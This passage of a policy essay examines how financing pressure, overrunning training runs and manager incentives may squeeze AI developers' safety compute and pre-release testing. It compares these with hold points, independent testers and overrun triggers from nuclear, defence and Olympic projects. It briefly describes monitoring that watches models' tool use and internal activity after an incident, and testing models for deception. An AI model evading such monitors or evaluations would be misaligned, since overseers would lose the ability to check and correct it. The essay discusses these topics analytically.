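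Borrowed money also funds much of the build-out. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to more than double their AI-related bond issues in 2026, to over $305 billion. That would be about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put the cloud companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

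The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. The warning is about the financial system, but it also matters for safety budgets, because a shock that hit several developers at once would shrink all their flexible budgets and leave each of them with few buyers for spare computing power.

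Debt can also make a construction overrun affect a safety budget years later. Tolomia reports that a bank sold $14 billion of bonds tied to Oracle's Michigan campus. If the owner borrowed at 6% to cover the $9 billion added to the original estimate, the interest alone would be $540 million a year. An AI company renting the site would probably pay some of that through its rent, which would be one more fixed cost.

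Stock listings add a different pressure. SpaceX listed in June 2026, Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October, and Parekh expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. A listed company reports its revenue and profit every quarter, and investors compare them with forecasts. Investors have no comparable figure for accidents that were prevented. But without the filing, nobody outside Anthropic would know the size of its commitments.

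### How managers divide what is left

The proportional cut in the example assumes managers treat all flexible work alike, but two theories from outside AI suggest they may cut safety by more than its share.

The first theory comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies employees who divide their time between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, employees give up bonus pay with every hour they spend on the other task, so they neglect it. An example is teachers who earn bonuses for test scores and spend less time on anything the tests leave out.

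Suppose an engineer willingly works 40 hours a week without a bonus, spending 30 on capability and 10 on safety as the company asks. The company then offers a bonus for benchmark scores, and the engineer starts working 45 hours, all on capability. The company has gained 15 hours of capability work and lost 10 hours of safety work. If an hour of safety work is worth more than an hour and a half of capability work, the company would have done better to pay no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom reached the general conclusion that when an important task is hard to measure, strong rewards for the other tasks can be worse than none.

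Benchmark scores, revenue and release dates are easy to measure, and some safety work is too. A company can count the alerts its staff investigated or the standard tests a model passed. Progress on a danger that nobody has observed yet is much harder to measure. The theory therefore predicts that exploratory safety research would suffer most, while routine testing might hold up well.

One of Holmström and Milgrom's remedies is to give the two kinds of task to different people. Most large developers have done this by setting up safety teams. But those teams still have to ask for chips from executives who answer for products and revenue, so separating the jobs doesn't remove the problem unless the safety team also controls its own budget.

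Nelson Repenning and John Sterman gave the second theory in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), which drew on case studies of companies trying to improve their manufacturing and product development. They found that skipping preventive work raises output at first. A team with 100 hours a week might spend 80 on production and 20 on maintenance and training. If it drops the maintenance and training, output rises at once from 80 units a week to 100. If the neglect then makes each hour 5% less productive every month, output is still above 80 after four months but falls to 77 after five and 54 after a year.

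By then the team spends its days fixing breakdowns and has no time to restart the maintenance. Restarting it would also reduce output further before it improved anything. Repenning and Sterman observed that managers tend to blame the workers for the decline and reward those who are good in a crisis, so the pattern continues.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack partly fits this pattern. According to OpenAI, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and checked each workload before letting it resume. Before the attack, its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Stronger controls earlier might have taken fewer resources than the emergency did. But OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and it may simply have misjudged the danger elsewhere.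 The public record doesn't show that anyone dropped prevention to save time or chips.

If rewards are the problem, safety's share should stay low until the company changes what it rewards. If neglected prevention is the problem, the share should jump after an incident and could then gradually fall as people forget the incident. The increases of late 2026 are too recent to show which explanation fits better.

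### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team less than a year later.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing in between. The sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests for flex computing. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

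Tech Brew reported in April 2026 that, according to the New Yorker, the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Older chips may be too slow or have too little memory for experiments on the newest models.

The promise was also so vague that a breach would have been hard to prove. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI might have claimed to be on track, though it disbanded the team in the first year.

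Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, safety's share of its computing power would have shrunk, because the promise applied to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year, according to You. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fixed amount equal to 20% of the 2023 total would be about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three.

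The reason the team got so little is less clear. Five sources said its problems grew worse after November 2023. That month Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman soon returned. Some said the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. The episode is good evidence that safety can lose out when teams inside a company compete for computing power. But neither account mentions an overrunning training run, so it is weak evidence that overruns are the reason.

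The shortage of chips may also have led staff to leave OpenAI. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told the magazine that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left. That is one former employee's estimate, and people left for several reasons.

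OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike left, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for future ones. If OpenAI gave computing power to that testing instead, its total computing power for safety may have fallen by less than the Superalignment team's share suggests.

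### What developers disclosed in 2026

The clearest figure published by any leading developer is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research driven by AI systems used about 12%.

The 6% is a share of research computing only. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27–38% of the company's computing spending. If research took about 70%, safety's share of all computing spending would be about 4%. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would be roughly $1.7 billion a year, a very large sum for safety research.

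The 6% figure covers only one week, so a single large safety experiment, or a pause in a large training run, could change it noticeably. It also predates November's transfer of staff to safety work. There is no comparable public figure for 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether 6% was a rise or a fall.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety while it paused some training. OpenAI has described this shift without giving a total. The largest safety overhead it has quantified is the 20% for monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on its more capable models, and whenever Astra uses tools.

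If the monitored work used 30% of a developer's computing power, monitoring would use another 6 percentage points, more than the 4% that all of Anthropic's safety work appears to use. A developer could therefore double its safety share by turning on monitoring, without running any more experiments. Monitoring makes current models safer to train and use but does less to prepare for the next ones, so a useful disclosure would list it separately from research.

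### Proposals for a minimum share

A minimum share for safety would keep it from absorbing all of a shortfall. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research whose results are open to outsiders. IFP, a think tank, has proposed that if automated AI research passed set danger thresholds, governments would encourage companies to move chips and staff out of that research and into other uses, such as serving customers.

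Going from 6% to a third of research computing would mean more than five times as much for safety at Anthropic. How much that would achieve depends on how quickly the returns fall. Gan's model assumes that

speed of safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

where the speed is 1 when safety gets 5% of all computing power. The first half is what researchers learn without any dedicated computing, for example by studying models already in use.

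| Safety's share of all computing power | Speed of learning |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.21 |
| 18.3% (a third of the model's research computing) | 1.46 |

On these assumptions, a one-third minimum would speed up safety researchers' learning by less than 50%, and the 50% cut in the budget example would slow it by only 15%. But nobody has measured how much these researchers can learn without dedicated chips. If they could learn nothing without them, the same cut would slow their learning by 29%, and the one-third minimum would nearly double its speed.

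Gan also asks where the chips should come from. If the developer takes them from customers, customers lose service at once. If it takes them from capability research, customers wait longer for better models and for the research chips to become free to serve them. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, taking chips from customers sacrifices less if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing power once the research is finished. But if a developer spends enough on research, taking chips from it causes little delay. Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts puts the company in that position, so it would sacrifice less by taking chips from capability research. The model limits how long any advance may be delayed, but it doesn't include rivals that react to the slowdown.

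A rule that sets a minimum share for safety also gives developers an incentive to relabel work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a developer below the minimum would be tempted to count all of that training as safety. A minimum share of spending would be easier to audit than a minimum share of computing power, but a company could meet it by hiring safety researchers without giving them any computing power.

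### Why a falling share may not matter

Safety and capability spending can rise together, even if safety's share falls. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on computing, which was $433 million in 2023, grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, safety spending would shrink only if its share fell by more than three quarters in a year. At OpenAI, where spending triples each year, the share would have to fall by more than two thirds.

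Reliable models are also easier to sell. Amodei argues that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially. This is convincing for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files, but less so for rare disasters. A customer can't tell whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and other people would bear most of the harm. Holmström and Milgrom's theory applies to customers as much as to managers, since customers, too, can reward only what they can see.

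Larger models may also make safety research more productive. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". More capable models can also do some of the work themselves. OpenAI expects its models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models.

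Whether a smaller share of a growing budget is enough for safety depends on whether the need for safety work grows as fast as capability. Some of the work is a one-off cost. If researchers find a good way to detect deception, they can use it on many models, so its share of the budget can fall without harm. Other costs rise with use. A developer that runs four times as many agents needs about four times as much monitoring, so if monitoring's share fell, some agents would run unwatched. New abilities also create new work, because someone has to devise tests for them.

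Amodei doesn't think the industry's growth will produce enough safety research on its own. He uses the argument about better models to support slowing down, so that researchers have a year or two to learn from those models before more dangerous ones arrive. Rapid growth in spending gives researchers more chips each month, but it may also shorten the time they have to use them before the more dangerous models arrive.

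### What data would show crowding out

A low share for safety doesn't prove that other work is crowding it out, since the company may have planned a low share from the start. Proof would require records of what safety teams were due to receive, what they got and why the two differed. The most informative records would show what happened to safety teams' computing jobs in the weeks when a capability run needed more chips than planned. If the run was crowding out safety work, those teams would face longer queues, refused requests and postponed experiments in those weeks but not in others.

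The companies probably have most of this data. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI had quarterly budgets and a process for refusing requests for extra resources, so it could compare the refusals with the progress of its training runs. Anthropic worked out the split for one week in July. Neither company has published figures covering several months or a list of refused requests.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every developer log its computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Each published report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities. In the paper's hypothetical example of a company under no restrictions, 66% of computing power goes to improving capabilities, 19% to other customer use, 4% to filters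 against misuse, and 4% to research that doesn't advance capabilities. The other 7% is idle.

They want to verify a slowdown in capability research, for which precision matters less. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, the error is larger than the entire share for safety research in their example. Their categories would also hide some safety work, because they count any project that benefits capabilities as capability research.

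Even with honest reports, it would take time to tell whether safety's share falls during overruns. If that share normally varied by about one percentage point from one report to the next, a reliable test for a one-point fall would need roughly 16 reports from periods with overruns and 16 from periods without. At one report every two weeks, that is more than a year of data from each company.

Outside evaluators could learn more quickly by reading internal records. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor how it allocates computing power. If that access includes records of refused compute requests and waiting times, the evaluators could check whether safety work loses chips when a training run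 overruns.

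## Project controls that protect testing, and how well they work

Late projects have cut tests for decades, so the governments and companies that pay for large projects have tried several controls to prevent this. One is to stop work until someone has accepted the test results. Another is to have testers report to someone other than the project manager. A third requires a new decision after a large overrun, and a fourth reserves resources that only testers can use. AI developers have adopted parts of the first two and almost nothing of the other two.

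### Hold points and stage reviews

A hold point is a stage that work may not pass until a named party has accepted the evidence. Nuclear regulators use strict ones. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the licence for the first of two new reactors listed almost 400 inspections, tests and analyses. Managers had strong reasons to hurry, but the owner could not legally load fuel until the federal regulator agreed that the reactor met all the requirements. In 2021 inspectors found that workers had not properly separated some of the cables for safety equipment, and the owner had to correct the work. The regulator allowed fuel loading in August 2022, when the reactor was about six years late.

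Most organisations use a milder version, the stage review, in which senior managers decide at the end of each stage whether a project should continue. How often they stop projects varies enormously, and drug companies stop most of theirs. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the trade association BIO and two data companies, implies that of every 100 drugs entering human trials, 52 pass the first phase, 15 pass the second, and about nine reach the regulator, which approves eight. The companies therefore drop about 91 of the 100 themselves. Many of those drugs don't work, but the companies also know early what evidence the regulator will want.

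Managers seem to find new technology harder to give up. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* (1998), Jeffrey Schmidt and Roger Calantone gave managers disappointing news about hypothetical products and found them more willing to keep funding the more innovative ones. Frontier models are among the most innovative products, so managers may find them especially hard to give up.

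People can also work around a hold point. American law bars full-rate production of a weapon until its operational tests are complete, but allows production at a lower rate in the meantime. Lockheed Martin built its early F-35s under that exception. An AI company could similarly use an untested model in its own research or offer it to selected customers as a preview.

The leading AI developers' safety frameworks are hold points the companies set for themselves. A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. The developer writes the standard, runs the tests and judges the results. It can also change the standard, as Anthropic did when it rolled back its commitment to pause. A company can still stop a model under its own standards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders may read the evidence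 differently, as METR did when it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

### The two-week wait and the 30-day window

Anthropic's 14-day wait protects testing mainly because it begins when training ends, so a late training run can't shorten it. The wait is just long enough for ten business days of outside evaluation, which is what METR had with Opus 5.5. But it covers only the model's use in research aimed at making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Unless another rule applies, it also ends after two weeks whatever the evaluators have found.

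Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's own wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with rivals. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

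A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait lengthens a 90-day development cycle by up to 16% and a 28-day cycle by up to 50%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

Lifland (2026), in the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that keeping the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a computer model with very wide uncertainty, and they measure the time gained before powerful AI arrives, not the quality of the testing done in that time.

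The US government also has a hold point, though it is hard to say how binding it is. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out licensing. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and treats the result as licensing in practice.

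| Control | When it applies | Who judges the evidence | If the evidence is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle's licence | Before fuel loading | The federal regulator | Loading is illegal |
| A developer's safety framework | Before certain training, internal use or release | The developer | The developer adds safeguards, delays the model or changes the framework |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | After training a model that advances the frontier | Nobody has to | The wait still ends on time, unless another rule applies |
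| US voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before release | The government | Unclear: the order creates no licence, but officials have used other powers |

The government's framework also lacks a public standard. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not say how the framework worked. Vogtle's owner knew years in advance which tests the reactor had to pass, but outsiders can't tell what an AI model has to pass, or whether a developer running late could offer the government five days instead of 30.

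### Testers who do not answer to the project manager

Testers whose careers depend on a project's manager have a reason to play down bad results. Congress tried to remove that reason in 1983, when it created the Pentagon's operational test office. The office's director approves the test plans for major weapons and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The military can't begin full-rate production of a weapon until the director has reported on its tests, but the report doesn't have to be favourable.

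In November 2000 the Pentagon's operational testing office judged the V-22 aircraft too unreliable for service. The Navy's own testers had judged it more favourably. The office therefore gave Congress a second opinion, but it could not order more tests or cancel the aircraft. The Defense Department, whose weapons the office criticises, also controls its staffing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, though its legal duties stayed the same.

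NASA made a similar change after the Columbia accident. The investigators recommended that an authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule should control technical requirements and any exemptions from them. NASA now gives senior engineers and safety officials a line of authority separate from its programme managers. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch, because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank that engineers had not redesigned. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle returned safely, which doesn't prove he was right. But during Columbia's last flight, the engineers' concerns had stopped with middle managers, whereas in 2006 the objection reached the head of the agency before the launch, and he had to take responsibility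 for rejecting it.

The best evidence that independence changes what testers report comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a random half of 473 plants by assigning the auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to state falsely that a plant met the standard, and that the plants they audited then polluted less.

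The researchers changed several things at once, so the rechecks may explain as much of the effect as the payment does. Pollution is also easy to measure a second time, but two competent evaluators can examine the same AI model and honestly disagree about its intentions.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer should give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training methods as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture are also working as evaluators.

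Having evaluators already inside the company addresses a weakness of testing just before release, because they can see a training run fall behind and ask what will happen to the tests. But they can only report what they see and, unlike a nuclear regulator, have no power to stop the work.

The evaluators' independence is also unsettled. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what information evaluators should receive. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for this work. If Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture, it would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. That is too little to make Accenture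 financially dependent on Anthropic, though a small nonprofit would depend on the same contract. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want the technology to look safe.

The terms for publishing have improved a little. Anthropic had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

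Other developers have made weaker promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before the standards are known.

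Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An annual audit can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but it is too infrequent to protect the testing of each model. At Google's recent rate of one release every 12 days, a developer would release about 30 models between audits.

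### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were among the OpenAI employees who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

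OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but didn't say what they were. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

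The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said that the company had given her access for recruitment work and that IT had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting its access.

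It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI has trade secrets and security weaknesses to protect, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But even if OpenAI is right, employees who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. A company that wants both secrecy and honest evaluation could write down in advance what staff may share with evaluators, and let someone outside the management chain hear disputes about it.

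### Forcing a new decision after an overrun

In 1982 the US Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy law to make the Pentagon reconsider weapons that become much more expensive. The law compares a weapon's cost per unit with both the current approved estimate and the original one.

| Type of breach | Rise over the current estimate | Rise over the original estimate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The Pentagon notifies Congress |
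| Critical | 25% | 50% | The programme ends unless the defence secretary certifies that it should continue |

To certify a programme, the secretary has to state that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that it matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it, and that its managers can control costs. The Pentagon also has to find the cause of the overrun, restructure the programme and revoke its most recent approval.

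The Pentagon has cancelled only a handful of programmes after a critical breach, such as the Navy's Area missile defence system in 2001, an armed reconnaissance helicopter in 2008 and a new presidential helicopter in 2009. In 2011 GAO counted 74 breaches of both types by 47 programmes since 1997. Many of the surviving programmes may have deserved to continue, but the Pentagon certifies them and also wants to buy the weapons.

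The Sentinel nuclear missile is the largest recent case. In January 2024 the Air Force reported that Sentinel's cost per missile had risen by at least 37%. That July the Pentagon certified it to continue, although the estimate for the whole programme had grown by 81% since 2020, to $140.9 billion. Officials blame the construction work, not the missile (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). They had hoped to reuse much of the infrastructure of the Minuteman III missiles, but most of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In 2025 the Air Force decided to build 450 new silos.

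The overrun led to a new plan, which is still incomplete. Changing missiles means replacing more than 600 facilities in five states (Scanlon 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*). In October 2026 the Air Force began a new environmental review, because it may need land it doesn't own for just over a quarter of the silos. The Pentagon revoked Sentinel's approval for full development during the Nunn-McCurdy review. A new decision is due by the end of 2026 (Losey 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*), but new cost figures were not ready as it approached (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). Work has continued without the approval. Engineers have stacked an inert missile, and the first flight tests are due in 2027 (Stassis 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical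 stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*).

### What an AI trigger could measure

No AI developer is known to have a rule like Nunn-McCurdy, and copying the law would be a mistake. It is triggered by increases in unit cost, which can mislead even for weapons. Suppose developing an aircraft costs $2 billion and building each one costs another $50 million. If the military buys 100, the cost per aircraft is $70 million. If it then cuts the order to 50, the cost per aircraft rises 29% to $90 million. That is a critical breach, even though the aircraft has not become more expensive to develop or build.

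If the trigger for a model programme were total spending, a developer could set it off by paying for extra safety tests and avoid it by cancelling tests. A developer could also avoid it by revising the baseline, as the Pentagon did by updating its estimates until 2005, when Congress added a comparison with the original estimate.

| Possible trigger | What it would catch | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
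| Research computing 25% above plan, excluding safety work | A programme that needs many more experiments than expected | Developers relabel experiments as safety work |
| Training finishes 25% late | Pressure on the tests that follow | Developers plan a longer run than they need |
| Evaluation gets 25% less time than planned | The cut itself | Developers plan short evaluations from the start |
| An ability far above the forecast | A model that needs more testing than planned | The forecast or the test is unreliable |

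The third trigger is the most direct and would also be the most sensitive. Suppose a developer plans 12 weeks of training and four of evaluation before a fixed release date. If training overran by one week, it would take only 8% longer than planned, too little to set off a 25% trigger on training time, but the delay would cut evaluation time by a quarter. The fourth trigger would cover models that finish on time but prove more dangerous than expected. It would make sense to use both, especially if the developer gave its plan to an outside evaluator when it approved the programme, so that nobody could quietly revise the plan later.

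The review would have to be quick. The Pentagon took about six months to certify Sentinel, longer than many training runs last. An AI developer could choose a few people who had not approved the model and give them a week to decide whether to move the release date, restore the tests or stop. Experience at banks suggests that changing the decision-makers should help.

### Resources that only testers can use

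The 2012 London Olympics had a fixed deadline. The original bid put the cost at about £4 billion. In 2007 the government replaced this with a £9.3 billion budget that included a £2.7 billion contingency, and ministers controlled the release of most of the contingency. The final cost was about £8.8 billion. The builders also aimed to finish the main venues a year early, which left time for more than 40 test events. A large reserve of money and time can therefore protect testing even when the date can't move. It also helped that the government set the reserve after learning that the first estimate was far too low.

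The reserve didn't prevent every late problem. About two weeks before the opening ceremony, the security company G4S admitted it could not provide enough trained guards, and the government sent 3,500 extra troops. Extra money could not have produced trained guards in two weeks, just as it can't quickly produce people who know how to test an AI model for deception.

No leading AI developer has said it keeps a protected reserve for testing, and the main American state laws don't require one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish information about new models, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue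 will have similar duties and 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law sets a minimum amount of money, time or computing power for testing.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise to give the people who manage serious risks suitable staff, money and computing power. The code lets each company decide what is suitable, and it doesn't require a reserve that other teams can't use.

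SB 53 could still make a voluntary reserve binding. If a developer wrote in its framework that every new frontier model would get at least 20 days of evaluation, breaking that promise would break the law. The developer could change the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons. Public embarrassment would probably matter more than the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The model in the earlier example, which earned $11.5 million a week, would bring in that much in about 15 hours.

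A 20-day testing period would be much better protected if it were counted from the end of training than if it were scheduled before a fixed release date. If training ran three weeks late, a fixed release date would leave no time for testing. Counting from the end of training would instead delay the release by three weeks and keep all 20 days.

Other teams can use a reserve of computing power when evaluators don't need it. On the $4 billion cluster from the earlier examples, setting aside 2% of the chips would cost about $20 million a year. Other teams could run small jobs on those chips on condition that evaluators could reclaim them within a day. The interrupted jobs would lose little work because engineers save checkpoints. The head of a model programme should not be able to cancel this condition, because evaluators would then lose the reserve as soon as the programme fell behind schedule.

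### What reviewers don't get to see

Any of these controls can turn into a formality. Officials can certify every troubled weapon, and a developer can complete every test in its framework without learning much about a new kind of model. Reviewers are especially easy to satisfy when the people under review choose what to show them. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived federal officials about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. The officials set the plane's training requirements and could have demanded more training, but they didn't know it was needed. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

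Bank supervision, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, has had a milder form of the same problem. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of large banks. He found that supervisors stationed at banks had become too deferential, partly because they needed the banks' cooperation to get information. Evaluators who spend a year in an AI company's offices and hope to keep their access may become too deferential as well.

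Rotating the evaluators and giving them automatic access to computing logs and test results would help. Random rechecks worked in Gujarat. These measures wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because an AI company's staff will usually understand its newest model better than any outside evaluator. But an evaluator can notice that a four-week test plan was cut to one week without understanding everything about the model.

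### What a delay costs the lead

A careful developer that stops to test may fall behind one that doesn't. The less careful developer could then build the most powerful models, and everyone might be less safe than if the careful one hadn't stopped. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

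The objection is much weaker against short delays. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, with other research continuing, will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. On that estimate, Anthropic has lost very little of its technical lead but has also gained very little time. It may have lost more commercially, since customers pay for finished models. Repeated delays could also add up. Five 14-day waits would take 70 days, most of a three-month lead, if no other useful work went on during them.

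Careful companies may also influence their rivals. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. By his own account, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Rules that bind every developer would avoid this dilemma, at least within one country. Amodei wants American law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block a dangerous model's release, training or internal use.

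### Critics of the current plans

Some critics think these controls are far from enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company, by racing, encourages others to race. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

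Amodei and Lifland also disagree about which hold points would work. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research but prefers to block training until safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland prefers the limits. He expects any decision to block a particular model to be contested, since nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well, but he still thinks the government should have the power to block one. Limits on computing power would be easier to check, because counting chips is easier than measuring risks. But they wouldn't guarantee that anyone tested a model properly, so they are a poor substitute for a hold point if the concern is rushed evaluation.

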